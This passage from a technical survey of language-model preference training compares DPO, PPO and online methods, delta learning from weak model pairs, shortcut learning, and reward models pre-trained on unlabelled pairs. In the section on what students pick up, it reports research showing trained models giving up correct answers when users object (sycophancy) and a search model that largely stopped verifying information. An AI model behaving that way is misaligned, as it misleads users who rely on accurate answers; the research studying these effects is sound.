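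The safety experiments give some evidence that both coverage and fresh samples matter. DPO on pairs unlike the starting model's own output produced safe answers 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe answers from the preference dataset before DPO raised this to 71.8%. Iterated DPO, which uses fresh answers, reached 99.9%, about the same as PPO's 99.5%. But its answers were far less helpful, scoring −2.96 on a learned scale against PPO's +1.69.

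PPO's lead over DPO was largest in competitive programming. On the CodeContests benchmark, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of problems after SFT, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterated DPO and none after DPO on existing solutions. The DPO model wrote many meaningless snippets, as one might expect if training had shifted probability to text outside the pairs. PPO's reward came from running test cases, so this result is not evidence for a learned reward model. PPO also needed careful tuning. On the introductory problems of another programming benchmark, untuned PPO scored 18.0%, compared with 38.6% for the SFT model and 44.4% for tuned PPO.

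Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller difference. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model with each method on each of five preference datasets and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO was ahead by 0.7 points on average. It led by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. The choice of dataset mattered more, since the average scores of DPO models trained on 14 different datasets ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. In factual knowledge, however, all of those models stayed within about a point of one another and of the starting model, so the pairs did not teach them new facts.

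Ivison and colleagues also replaced the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same pairs. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 53.0 to 58.0, but the overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. This fits the idea that a modest reward model is enough for many tasks, though a stronger one helped in mathematics, where checking an answer can require redoing the reasoning.

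PPO differs from DPO in the algorithm, the use of a reward model and the freshness of the answers, so we can't tell from either comparison which difference produced the gain. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, isolated freshness by using the same scorer for every method. All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An automatic checker marked the math answers, and an existing reward model, Athene, scored the chat answers. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the answers before training. The other versions used answers from the current policy or from a copy updated every few training steps. The reinforcement learning algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

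| Training method | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, answers from a copy updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Math500 is a set of mathematics problems, and the other two are chat benchmarks, judged here by GPT-4o. With fresh answers, DPO caught up with reinforcement learning. The two were level in mathematics, and each led on one chat benchmark. The answers didn't have to be completely fresh in mathematics, where updating the copy only every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step, but that interval made chat training unstable. In the math runs, the chosen answers lost little probability, so displacement was not a serious problem, and adding an imitation term didn't help.

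This is strong evidence for training on fresh samples, at least for one model and one reward model. It doesn't contradict the argument that scoring new answers adds no information, because that argument concerns a reward model trained on the same pairs as the policy. Athene had learned from other data, so its scores could give the policy information that the existing pairs lacked. The result also limits the case for DPO, because fresh pairs have to be marked, and in Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments a reward model marked them. Closing the gap therefore meant giving up the simplicity that had made DPO attractive. The chat gains also don't show a general improvement, since the online DPO model trained only on chat fell from 47.4 to 35.0 on Math500.

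A remedy that takes less work is to keep the old pairs but give more weight to those the current policy is more likely to produce. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) describes one such method, weighted preference optimization, as an approximation to learning from fresh answers. Apart from the weight, the loss on each pair still depends only on the margin, so the chosen answer can still become less likely.

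Fresh answers are of little use if the policy rarely writes good ones. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared methods on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, online reinforcement learning did slightly worse than the best methods using fixed data and used 46 times as much compute. At 1.5 billion parameters it came out ahead, scoring 58.0% against 54.4% for SFT and 49.8% for DPO. The paper attributes this to the larger model solving enough problems for its own solutions to become useful training material. None of the 20 variants of DPO's loss significantly beat the original. The choice of method mattered only for the skill being trained. The methods differed by as much as 19.3 points on GSM8K but by less than half a point, on average, across three tests of general reasoning, where none of them meaningfully changed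 the model's starting scores.

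## Learning from the gap between two weak answers

Most preference datasets rely on a strong model to write the chosen answers or to judge them. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model could instead learn from two weak answers. If one is better than the other, the model may learn how to improve from the difference between them, even if it can already write something better than either.

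The hypothesis is that some naturally occurring pairs meet two conditions. First, the chosen answer is no better than what the model can already produce, so imitating it through SFT lowers the model's performance or at best leaves it unchanged. Second, preference training on the pair still lifts the model above the level of the chosen answer. Because the hypothesis is only that such pairs exist, a pair that fails these conditions doesn't refute it.

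The simplest test counted bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. But when Geng and colleagues used DPO to train it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, the average rose to 81.1, and nearly every word was a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 1.1, and using pairs with three headings on both sides left it almost unchanged, at 6.1. So the model learned the direction of the difference and went far beyond the examples. The pairs didn't show how many headings were too many. This is harmless when more is always better, as with correct answers, but too many headings make an answer worse.

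The first gains were small when the paired answers differed in general quality instead of headings. Geng and colleagues removed from a public preference dataset all answers from models at least as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and trained the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. DPO raised the larger model's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.5, while training it to imitate the chosen answers instead lowered the score to 56.1.

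### Small teachers for a larger student

The largest gains came from an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI's open chat model, that had been through SFT but not yet preference training. To make the original preference data, Tülu 3's developers had taken about 271,000 prompts, collected answers from models with as many as 72 billion parameters, and paid OpenAI about $10,000 to have GPT-4o grade them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, which they call the student. For their best dataset, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 wrote every chosen answer and the 1.5-billion-parameter version wrote every rejected one. They always counted the larger model's answer as better, without grading either one.

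| Preference data | Average of the model writing the chosen answers | Student's average afterward |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original data, judged by GPT-4o | many models | 63.0 |

Assuming that the larger model wrote the better answer was a fair substitute for judging each pair. This rule agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of the pairs in the best dataset. The student averaged 63.4 across 11 benchmarks when trained with the rule's labels and 62.9 when GPT-4o relabeled the same pairs.

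The student had strong teachers during SFT, when it learned from answers written by people and by GPT-4o, so only the preference stage lacked strong supervision. Qwen 2.5 3B, one of its teachers in that stage, is also weak only on average. It scored 63.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, while the student rose from 31.2 to 42.6. GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, gives cleaner evidence that a student can learn from weaker models. Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7 on it, slightly below the student's initial 76.0, and pairs from the two small Llama models raised the student to 81.5. About a third of the total gain from the best dataset came from the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, but the average of the other ten benchmarks also rose by more than 4 points.

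Geng and colleagues tested how large the gap between two answers has to be by pairing seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 in all 21 combinations and having GPT-4o grade a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. The student improved more as the average gap widened, up to about 0.55 points, where the gains leveled off. The original Tülu 3 data and the much cheaper pairs both have gaps larger than that, which may be why the cheaper pairs did as well. The quality of the chosen answers mattered less. Once they were about as good as the student's own, better ones added little.

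Two of the 21 datasets made the student worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen answers, and either the 32B or the 14B model wrote the rejected ones. During training, the student became less likely to produce either answer, as in the likelihood displacement described earlier. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both answers are far better than the student's own, making the rejected one less likely causes the student to unlearn good behavior.

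Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, found similar gains with a newer student, Qwen3-8B. Its average on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 72.5 to between 73.3 and 77.2, depending on which two smaller models supplied the answers. The labels were noisy, since both answers to a reasoning question were wrong in most pairs, and when only one was correct, the larger model had written it about two-thirds of the time. Combining several pairs of teachers raised the average further, to 79.3, but only when Sun and colleagues trained a separate set of parameter changes on each pair and merged them afterward. Mixing all the data in one training run gave 74.9, below the best single pair's 77.2. Some pairs failed, including two sizes of ZeroSearch, a model that learned to search the web in a simulation, whose answers lowered the student's score on multi-step questions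 by 1.3 points.

### A proof for a much simpler learner

Geng and colleagues also prove that two weak teachers can improve a better student in logistic regression. The student is a classifier with a list of weights θ. Its input x is a list of numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution, and it answers yes if the inner product of θ and x is positive and no otherwise. One list of weights, θ*, always gives the right answer. Any other list is wrong on a share of inputs equal to its angle with θ* divided by 180 degrees, so a higher cosine of that angle means a better classifier.

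Two teachers, θ_c and θ_r, label every input, and θ_c is right more often. The student learns to prefer θ_c's label y_c to θ_r's label y_r by minimizing

loss = −[log p(y_c|x) − log p(y_r|x)]

Where the teachers agree, the two terms cancel and the student learns nothing. If θ_c and θ_r both have length one, the average update over all inputs moves the student along the difference between the teachers, v = θ_c − θ_r.

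A case with four weights shows why this can help. Let the truth be (1, 0, 0, 0) and the student (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0). The student's cosine with the truth is 0.800, which makes it right on about 80% of inputs. The teachers are (0.5, 0, 0.866, 0) and (0.3, 0, 0, 0.954), right on about 67% and 60%. The difference between them is

v = (0.2, 0, 0.866, −0.954)

The first entry is positive because the better teacher is closer to the truth. A step of 0.05 along v takes the student to (0.81, 0.6, 0.043, −0.048). Its length is then 1.010, so its cosine with the truth is 0.81/1.010 = 0.802. The student has improved, even though both teachers are worse than it is. A step of 0.2 takes the student to (0.84, 0.6, 0.173, −0.191), and the cosine falls to 0.84/1.064 = 0.790.

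The longer step fails because v consists mostly of the teachers' mistakes, which supply its two large entries. These mistakes are at right angles to the student's weights, so they do little damage over a short distance. But the damage grows with the square of the distance, while the benefit grows only in proportion to it. Here the best step is about 0.054, and any step longer than 0.11 makes the student worse than before.

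A step of 0.05 toward the better teacher alone would have raised the cosine further, to 0.808, although fully imitating that teacher would bring it down to 0.5. The advantage of using the difference between the teachers is clearer when both are worse than chance. Suppose their cosines are −0.3 and −0.5, with mistakes in the same two places as before. The first entry of v is still 0.2, and a step of 0.05 again brings the student's cosine to 0.802, whereas the same step toward the better teacher alone would lower it to 0.794.

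The general condition for a short step to help is

κ = (α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀s > 0

Here α_c, α_r and α₀ are the cosines with the truth for the two teachers and the student, and s measures how closely the mistakes in v align with the student's. In the first example s is zero, so κ is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. If the better teacher were (0.5, 0.866, 0, 0), equally accurate but wrong in the same way as the student, κ would be about −0.34, and the step of 0.05 would lower the student's cosine with the truth to 0.782.

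When a model has thousands of weights, mistakes in random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so an unlucky pair of teachers is rare. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of teacher pairs will help the student if the model has more than 2,000 weights.

The proof settles the question in principle, but language models differ from its learner in important ways. Their mistakes aren't random. Two sizes of Qwen 2.5 share much of their training, and a student that learned from similar web text probably shares some of their mistakes. The theorem also assumes a linear classifier, a truth that the classifier can represent perfectly, a simpler loss than DPO's, and a training run of the right length, which depends on the unknown truth. Under those assumptions, a larger gap between the teachers always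 means a larger expected gain, so the theorem doesn't explain the plateau at 0.55 or the harm from the 72B-over-32B pairs.

### Shortcuts in pairs from two fixed models

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues argue in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) that the errors in such pairs are systematic. If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, any consistent difference between their answers predicts the label, even if it has nothing to do with quality.

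Suppose the larger model uses bold text in a share p_c of its answers and the smaller one in a share p_r. A classifier that looks only for bold text, and guesses at random when both answers or neither have it, picks the chosen answer with probability

1/2 + 1/2 |p_c − p_r|

If 90% of chosen answers and 30% of rejected answers use bold text, only the chosen answer does in 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of pairs. In another 34% the classifier has to guess, and it gets half of those right, so its total accuracy is 80%. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce this figure, because the shares stay the same. A student can also learn the shortcut when the overall gap is near zero. If the larger model uses more bold text in math and less in coding, the differences cancel in the average, but a student can tell math from code and use each difference. When many models write the answers and a judge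 ranks them, a model that uses a lot of bold text will sometimes win and sometimes lose. This weakens the shortcut, unless better answers tend to use more bold text.

To see how much this matters, Curci and colleagues took a preference dataset made for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. The dataset's original answers came from many models, and another model judged them. They replaced all the answers with ones from a single pair of models, and repeated this with five different pairs. OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model the dataset was designed for, averaged 38.75 on four benchmarks before this training. The original data raised that average by 4.80 points, while the single-pair data changed it by −0.14 points on average, ranging from −0.88 to +0.67. Six other chat models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters all improved with the original data. With answers from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B instead, three of them got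 worse and the other three improved less.

The students showed signs of having learned shortcuts. They learned to rank the single-pair training data far more accurately than the judged data (a difference of about 27%) without doing better on benchmarks. In the Qwen and Gemma pairs, the larger model's answer was the longer one more than 80% of the time. The OLMo 2 pairs had no such length bias, but formatting still revealed which model wrote each answer. For answers to GSM8K problems, Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 11 features such as bold text, bullet points and the symbols around the final result. The chance that it scored a random preferred answer above a random rejected one was 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another, compared with 50% for guessing.

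This shows that shortcuts were available, but not how much of the poor result they caused. As an indirect test, Curci and colleagues took answers from nine models, sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark scores, and marked the answer from the higher tier as chosen. Compared with the single pairs, the average gain rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma2-2B and from 0.15 to 0.54 for Qwen1.5-4B, but fell slightly for Mistral 7B. In every case, this made up well under half of the shortfall from judged data. The nine-model dataset also differed in which models wrote the answers and how the answers were ranked. When Curci and colleagues mixed nearly the same models used in the single pairs, the benefit was at most about 0.4 points. Variety seems to help, but most of the advantage of judged data must come from something else, perhaps the judge.

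*Learning from One Another* proposes another way to avoid the problem, which is to have one model write both answers, with small deliberate failures added to the rejected one. The two answers should then differ less in style.

Shortcuts can't ruin the training in every case, since Geng and colleagues also used fixed pairs of models and matched the results from judged data. They did so again with OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which scored 55.0 after training on weak pairs and 54.8 after training on its original preference data. Student size may explain why the two studies differ, since four of the seven students in Curci and colleagues' work had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Their larger students also did poorly, with Qwen1.5-7B losing 3 points, but those were finished chat models, and the finished Llama models in Geng and colleagues' tests had gained little too.

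How the student compares with its teachers may matter more. OLMo2-1B-SFT scores 51.9 on GSM8K, while two of the models that wrote rejected answers for it, OLMo2-1B-Instruct and Gemma2-9B, score 67.5 and 79.5. The student got worse with each of the three pairs whose rejected answers came from those models, and improved slightly with the two whose rejected answers came from Qwen3-0.6B. This resembles the failure of the 72B-over-32B pairs, where training also made the student less likely to give answers that were probably better than its own. Five pairs are too few to be sure of the pattern. Curci and colleagues also found that training on single-pair data needed unusually small learning rates and often did serious harm at ordinary rates, much as a long step did in the four-weight example. Delta learning can evidently match judged data, but it seems to need a well-chosen pair of teachers and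 careful tuning, so a judged pool of many models is the safer choice.

### What else the student picks up

Developers of leading open models have still adopted delta learning. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, uses about 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B's answer is marked as better than Qwen3-0.6B's, along with a similar number of judged pairs. SmolLM3, another open model, used a similar setup, according to the RLHF Book's *from research to practice*.

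In Olmo 3, these pairs made the model more likely to give up a correct answer when the user objected. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study had answered correctly, followed by objections such as "Are you sure?" The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gave in 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO. When they trained the SFT version on the Qwen3 pairs alone, the rate was 35%. When they reversed the labels, it fell to 0.6%.

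Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and the student learned from that contrast. Across 15 students trained with different teachers, the logarithm of the ratio of the two teachers' rates accounted for about 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Training only to imitate the chosen answers produced less than half of the increase. Six other training methods that contrast good and bad answers raised the rate at least as much as DPO.

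Yet the data contain almost nothing that looks like sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn. A search found 11 in which the user corrects a fact, and the model doesn't abandon a right answer in any of them. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible made no difference. The tendency is apparently spread thinly over the whole dataset, so inspecting individual pairs wouldn't reveal it. The judged half of the data raised the rate much less, which is consistent with a pool of many models diluting the habits of any one of them. Blank and colleagues studied only student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and only this form of sycophancy.

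Sun and colleagues found that a model learned both a useful habit and a harmful one from the same pairs. Training on pairs from two sizes of Search-R1, a model trained to answer questions by searching, raised Qwen3-8B's average score on search tasks from 50.7 to 53.7. Qwen3-8B adapted its searches to what it had found in 88.9% of sampled answers, up from 23.6%, but it verified information in only 5.3%, down from 57.2%.

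### New ability or ability already present

Some students outperform their teachers, as the GSM8K result with the small Llama models shows. But that result doesn't establish whether training on the pairs gave the student a new ability or drew out one it already had.

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined what the pairs teach in mathematical reasoning, using Nemotron-8B, a student model that was already good at it. Training the student to prefer s1-7B's solutions to s1-3B's, without checking whether any were correct, improved it about as much as training it to prefer correct to incorrect solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Training it to imitate s1-7B's solutions made it worse.

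The next experiment took all the solutions from one model, Nemotron-4B, and varied only whether the solutions in each pair were right or wrong. The student started at about 71.1% on math benchmarks and reached 73.0% when right solutions ranked above wrong ones. It reached 71.9% when both solutions were wrong, and it improved even when wrong solutions ranked above right ones. So learning which answers are correct can explain only part of the improvement.

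Lee and colleagues attribute the rest to the quality of the reasoning. They had another model grade each solution on five qualities, including whether each step follows from the one before. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in quality worked about as well as training on the full set of 16,500, and differences in how well the steps followed were the most reliable guide for choosing pairs. This makes their explanation plausible, but the four-way test doesn't rule out the possibility that practice on almost any pairs of worked solutions helps a little. Geng and colleagues found evidence against such a general effect in their own setting, where reversing the labels removed the gain.

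Either way, the student seems to be getting better at using knowledge it already has. When Lee and colleagues used stronger models for the chosen solutions, math results hardly changed, but science and coding results improved steadily. All the training problems were mathematical, so the programming knowledge needed for the coding test can't have come from the pairs. In Geng and colleagues' main experiment, the score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, rose by only 2.1 points, while the math and chat scores rose by 11.4 and 23.9.

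Geng and colleagues' results also show that training on the weak pairs brought Tülu 3 8B about as far in mathematics as Meta's own training had brought Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is built on the same Meta base model. After training on the weak pairs, the Tülu student scored 42.6 on MATH and 83.4 on GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained by other means, scored 43.0 and 83.7. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself on weak pairs, it gained only about half a point.

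Qwen3-8B is a partial counterexample because it was already a finished chat model and still gained 4.7 points from its best pair of teachers. It may have had more unused ability. To find out, researchers could have the student attempt each problem many times before it trains on the pairs. If it occasionally solves the problems that it solves reliably after training, the training has made existing ability more dependable. If it never solves some of them, the pairs have probably added something. Until such a test shows otherwise, the evidence better supports the view that weak pairs mostly draw out ability from earlier training, and that the possible gain depends on how much of that ability is still unused.

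## Reward models pre-trained on unlabelled pairs

The weak pairs used in delta learning need no judge, but someone still has to know which of the two models is better. Some researchers have gone further and looked for pairs that can be marked automatically, without any opinion about quality. They want to repeat what worked for language models, which train for a long time on a task that supplies its own answers and then briefly on human judgments.

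Marks from an AI judge are already cheap, but careful human judgment remains scarce. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of recreating ten preference datasets with GPT-4o. For about 850,000 pairs, writing the answers would cost about $3,700 and marking the better answer in each pair about $2,000, which is less than a cent per pair in total.

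### Recognizing which model wrote an answer

In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to recognize whether two texts come from the same language model. They call the method policy discriminative learning, or POLAR.

To make a training example, the researchers used the opening of a passage of ordinary text, up to 1,024 tokens, as the prompt. They then picked two models at random from a pool of 184, made up of 53 base models, 53 chat models and 78 snapshots taken during the training of another base model. One model continued the prompt twice, producing A₁ and A₂, and the other continued it once, producing B₁.

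Unlike an ordinary reward model, POLAR reads a reference answer along with the prompt and the candidate, and gives the candidate a score r. In pre-training, A₁ is the reference, and the loss has the Bradley–Terry form:

loss = −log σ(r(x, A₁, A₂) − r(x, A₁, B₁))

Nobody decides which continuation is better. If a weak model wrote A₁, then A₂ should win even when B₁ is far superior.

With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the score would equal, apart from a constant,

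log [P(candidate | same source as the reference) / P(candidate | different source)]

This resembles the formula behind DPO, in which the reward depends on how much more likely an answer is under the best policy than under the starting one. Dou and colleagues begin with that formula and argue that a reward model measures the difference between two policies.

Suppose the pool has only two models, and the first opens 60% of its answers with a greeting while the second opens 20% that way. If the reference opens with a greeting, the probability that the first model wrote it is 0.75. A candidate then opens with a greeting with probability 0.5 if it comes from the same model as the reference and 0.3 if it doesn't, so a candidate with a greeting scores log(0.5/0.3) = 0.51. A candidate without one scores log(0.5/0.7) = −0.34. A reward model can therefore do well at this task just by recognizing habits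 of style. In delta learning, such habits were a shortcut that could spoil the training, but here recognizing them is part of the task. The hope is that a reward model that can tell 184 models apart will also pick up differences in accuracy, relevance and reasoning.

POLAR learns from human judgments in a short second stage, called fine-tuning. Company staff ranked three answers to each of about 150,000 prompts. The best answer served as the reference, and POLAR learned to score the second-best above the worst. On a set of preference tests, the version with 1.8 billion parameters picked the better answer 66.3% of the time after pre-training alone and 74.0% after fine-tuning.

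Dou and colleagues also made a 7-billion-parameter version. They started from an existing language model and trained it on about 3.6 trillion tokens of generated text, which took 912 GPUs a little over a week. Fine-tuning took 16 GPUs about half an hour. POLAR thus replaces most of the labeling work with computation.

### What the pre-training adds

In reinforcement learning, POLAR scores the policy's answer against a reference answer, which trainers supply for every prompt. Dou and colleagues trained four chat models this way and tested them on 20 benchmarks. The larger POLAR raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 47.36 to 56.33 and that of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 64.49 to 70.47. The best competing reward model, which had 72 billion parameters, raised them to 49.64 and 67.15.

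About 60% of Llama's gain came from five chat benchmarks. On one of these, AlpacaEval, its score rose from 23.7 to 72.3. Its scores on the other 15 benchmarks rose by an average of 4.8 points, although its score on MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning, fell by 10.

POLAR had an advantage over the other reward models because it saw a strong model's answer to every prompt as a reference. Dou and colleagues also gave these references to the other reward models, but those had never trained with references and did better without them. A fairer test keeps the ranked answers the same and adds one component at a time. The table shows the average score of one policy, InternLM3-8B-Instruct, after training with each reward model.

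| Reward model | 1.8B version | 7B version |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 56.49 | 56.49 |
| Ordinary, without references | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| With references | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| With references and pre-training | 62.60 | 63.18 |

For the 7B version, an ordinary reward model gives 3.24 of the 6.69 points gained, references add 1.03, and pre-training adds 2.42. For the 1.8B version, pre-training adds 3.15 points, more than half of the total gain. Pre-training adds to what the references contribute, and it may help small reward models more, though these results come from a single policy.

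It is less clear why pre-training helps. The pre-trained versions had processed a huge amount of extra text, and no other version was trained on that text with a different objective, such as predicting the next token. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the extra text rather than from learning to tell models apart.

The benefit appeared only in reinforcement learning. The 7B version's accuracy on preference tests was nearly the same with pre-training (76.3%) as without it (76.5%), so accuracy on pairs was again a poor guide to results in reinforcement learning.

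### How much depends on the references

GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and two DeepSeek models wrote the references for the 1.25 million prompts used in reinforcement learning. Imitating the references directly worked much less well than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the policies were not simply copying stronger models. When Dou and colleagues used SFT to train InternLM3-8B on the same references, its average score was 56.44, almost the same as before. Qwen2.5-32B gained 1.3 points from imitation and 6.0 from reinforcement learning with POLAR.

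So the references alone don't explain the gains, but POLAR can't work without them, and a bad reference would presumably lead the policy toward bad answers. All the reinforcement learning used references from the same four strong models, so the results don't show how much the benefit would shrink with references from weaker models.

Even a good reference can be too narrow. In one of Dou and colleagues' examples, the question is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference gives the right number in one short sentence. The 7B POLAR gave these scores:

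| Candidate answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 0.69 |
| Right number, slightly different wording | −1.34 |
| Right number, after spelling out the word | −6.48 |
| Wrong number, in the reference's wording | −9.52 |

The scores are in a sensible order, but the score for the answer that shows its work is 70% of the way from the copy's score to the wrong answer's. In another example, the task was to sum up the novel *Dune* in one witty sentence. A good summary that took a different approach from the reference scored −6.92, only slightly above the −7.71 for a near copy of the reference with invented wizards in it. Dou and colleagues suggest using several references per prompt, which might allow for different kinds of good answers. They also mention early signs that a reference written for a similar problem could be reused, which would reduce the cost.

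The main difficulty for a developer trying to reach the frontier is where the references come from. A reward that measures closeness to o1's answers pushes a policy toward o1 but does little to help it surpass o1. A laboratory that already has the best model would need references from human experts, or perhaps from the best of many attempts by its own model.

### What the scaling curves predict

Dou and colleagues also measured how well POLAR's pre-training scales. They trained five models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters and fitted two curves to the loss on text held back from training:

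L = 0.9 N^−0.0425

L = 2.4 C^−0.0342

N is the number of parameters and C is the training compute, used as efficiently as possible. Ten times as many parameters multiply the loss by 10^−0.0425, or 0.907, a drop of about 9%. Ten times as much compute lowers it by about 8%. Halving the loss would take about 12 million times as many parameters or 630 million times as much compute.

If N counts individual parameters, the loss on the first curve falls from 0.42 at 50 million parameters to 0.37 at 1 billion, compared with 0.69 for guessing. So the probability the model typically gives the right candidate rises from about 65% to 69%.

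Both curves fit the measurements closely, but the finished POLAR models are larger than any model used for the fit. The curves also can't continue forever, because two language models sometimes write the same text. Nothing can tell the models apart in those cases, so the loss can't approach zero.

It's also uncertain how much a lower loss helps a policy. The loss measures how well the reward model tells models apart, and policies evidently differ in how much they benefit from that skill. By the first curve, going from 1.8 to 7 billion parameters should reduce the loss by nearly 6%, and the larger POLAR also trained on almost four times as much text. Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.6 points higher with the larger POLAR as its reward model than with the smaller one, and Qwen2.5-32B scored 1.9 points higher. The other two policies gained only about half a point.

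### Pairs from ordinary web pages

Fan and colleagues made unlabelled pairs without references or a pool of models. They split mathematical web text into passages of 1,536 tokens and cut each passage into a 512-token opening and its continuation. For each opening, the true continuation is the chosen text, and the continuations of other passages in the same batch are the rejected ones. A batch of 32 passages gives each opening 31 rejected continuations, or 992 comparisons in all. Training used only 11 million tokens, which is about 7,200 passages and 220,000 comparisons.

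This contrast tracks quality more closely than POLAR's does, because a good answer has to follow from the question. But a wrong derivation on a web page is still the actual continuation of its opening, so the method can't train a reward model to reject it.

The wrong continuations have to be plausible for the training to work. Starting from Llama-3.2-3B, training raised the average score on RewardBench 2 by as much as 7.7 points, but by 0.8 when Fan and colleagues cut the text only between sentences. They explain that cutting this way discarded a lot of text, which left each batch with unrelated passages. Without this restriction, many passages came from the same page and shared its subject, so the wrong continuations were harder to rule out.

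They also added a small penalty for scores far from zero. Without it, best-of-N sampling on grade-school math problems got worse as N grew and eventually did worse than picking at random. With the penalty, the picks improved as N grew and then leveled off.

The gain of 7.7 points was partly due to a low starting point. The trained model reached 36.2 on a test where guessing gives about 25. Its math score rose the most, by 16.1 points, and its safety score rose by 5.4 even though the training text was about mathematics. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead trained reward models on 26 million carefully selected labeled pairs. Their model of the same size scores 74.7.

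Fan and colleagues then used a stronger version, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to train two Llama policies in mathematics. They compared it with two of Liu and colleagues' reward models and with an untrained one, which was the same Qwen model with a randomly weighted scoring layer. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Reward model | 3B policy, MATH | 3B policy, GSM8K | 8B policy, MATH | 8B policy, GSM8K |
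|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Untrained | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Trained on web text | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |

The smaller policy gained 15.2 points on MATH with the trained reward model and 13.1 with the untrained one. Random weights contain no knowledge of mathematics, so perhaps the policy mainly learned to finish within the 512-token limit or to give its answer in the required form. The web text contributed only the difference between the two gains, which ranges from 0.7 to 2.1 points. Even that is somewhat uncertain, since every trained figure is the best result from five passes through the data. Still, the web-text model kept up with the Skywork models on GSM8K and fell clearly behind both only on MATH with the larger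 policy.

### Votes and carefully checked labels

Pairs can also come from judgments that people have already made for their own reasons. The 72-billion-parameter model that came second to POLAR learned from such pairs. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) collected about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, marked the answer with more net votes as chosen, and trained this model and smaller ones, down to 1.5 billion parameters, on the pairs.

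The choice of forum made a large difference. When reward models were trained on 800,000 pairs from each site, the StackExchange model scored 84.4 on the original RewardBench, the Reddit model 77.0 and the Quora model 69.0. Training only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board gave 83.3. Judgments about mathematical answers evidently carry over to other subjects, so it is less surprising that Fan and colleagues' math text improved safety scores.

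Training on more pairs improved some kinds of judgment but not others. When one answer contained a planted error or strayed from the question, models of every size got steadily better at rejecting it. On questions with a checkable answer, such as math and coding problems, the larger models improved on more of the tests than the smaller ones. On tests of what particular people or AI judges like, Wang and colleagues found no clear trend. They suggest that the models became more neutral about style during training, while some of these tests favor longer or richer answers.

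As with POLAR, the long training is meant to be followed by shorter training on human preferences. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on datasets of 7,000 to 800,000 pairs and report gains of more than 5% on many tests, with the largest gains where there were the fewest human pairs. They also report gains of 4% to 8% from using the model in their own RLHF, but these were measured on Alibaba's internal tests, which outsiders can't check.

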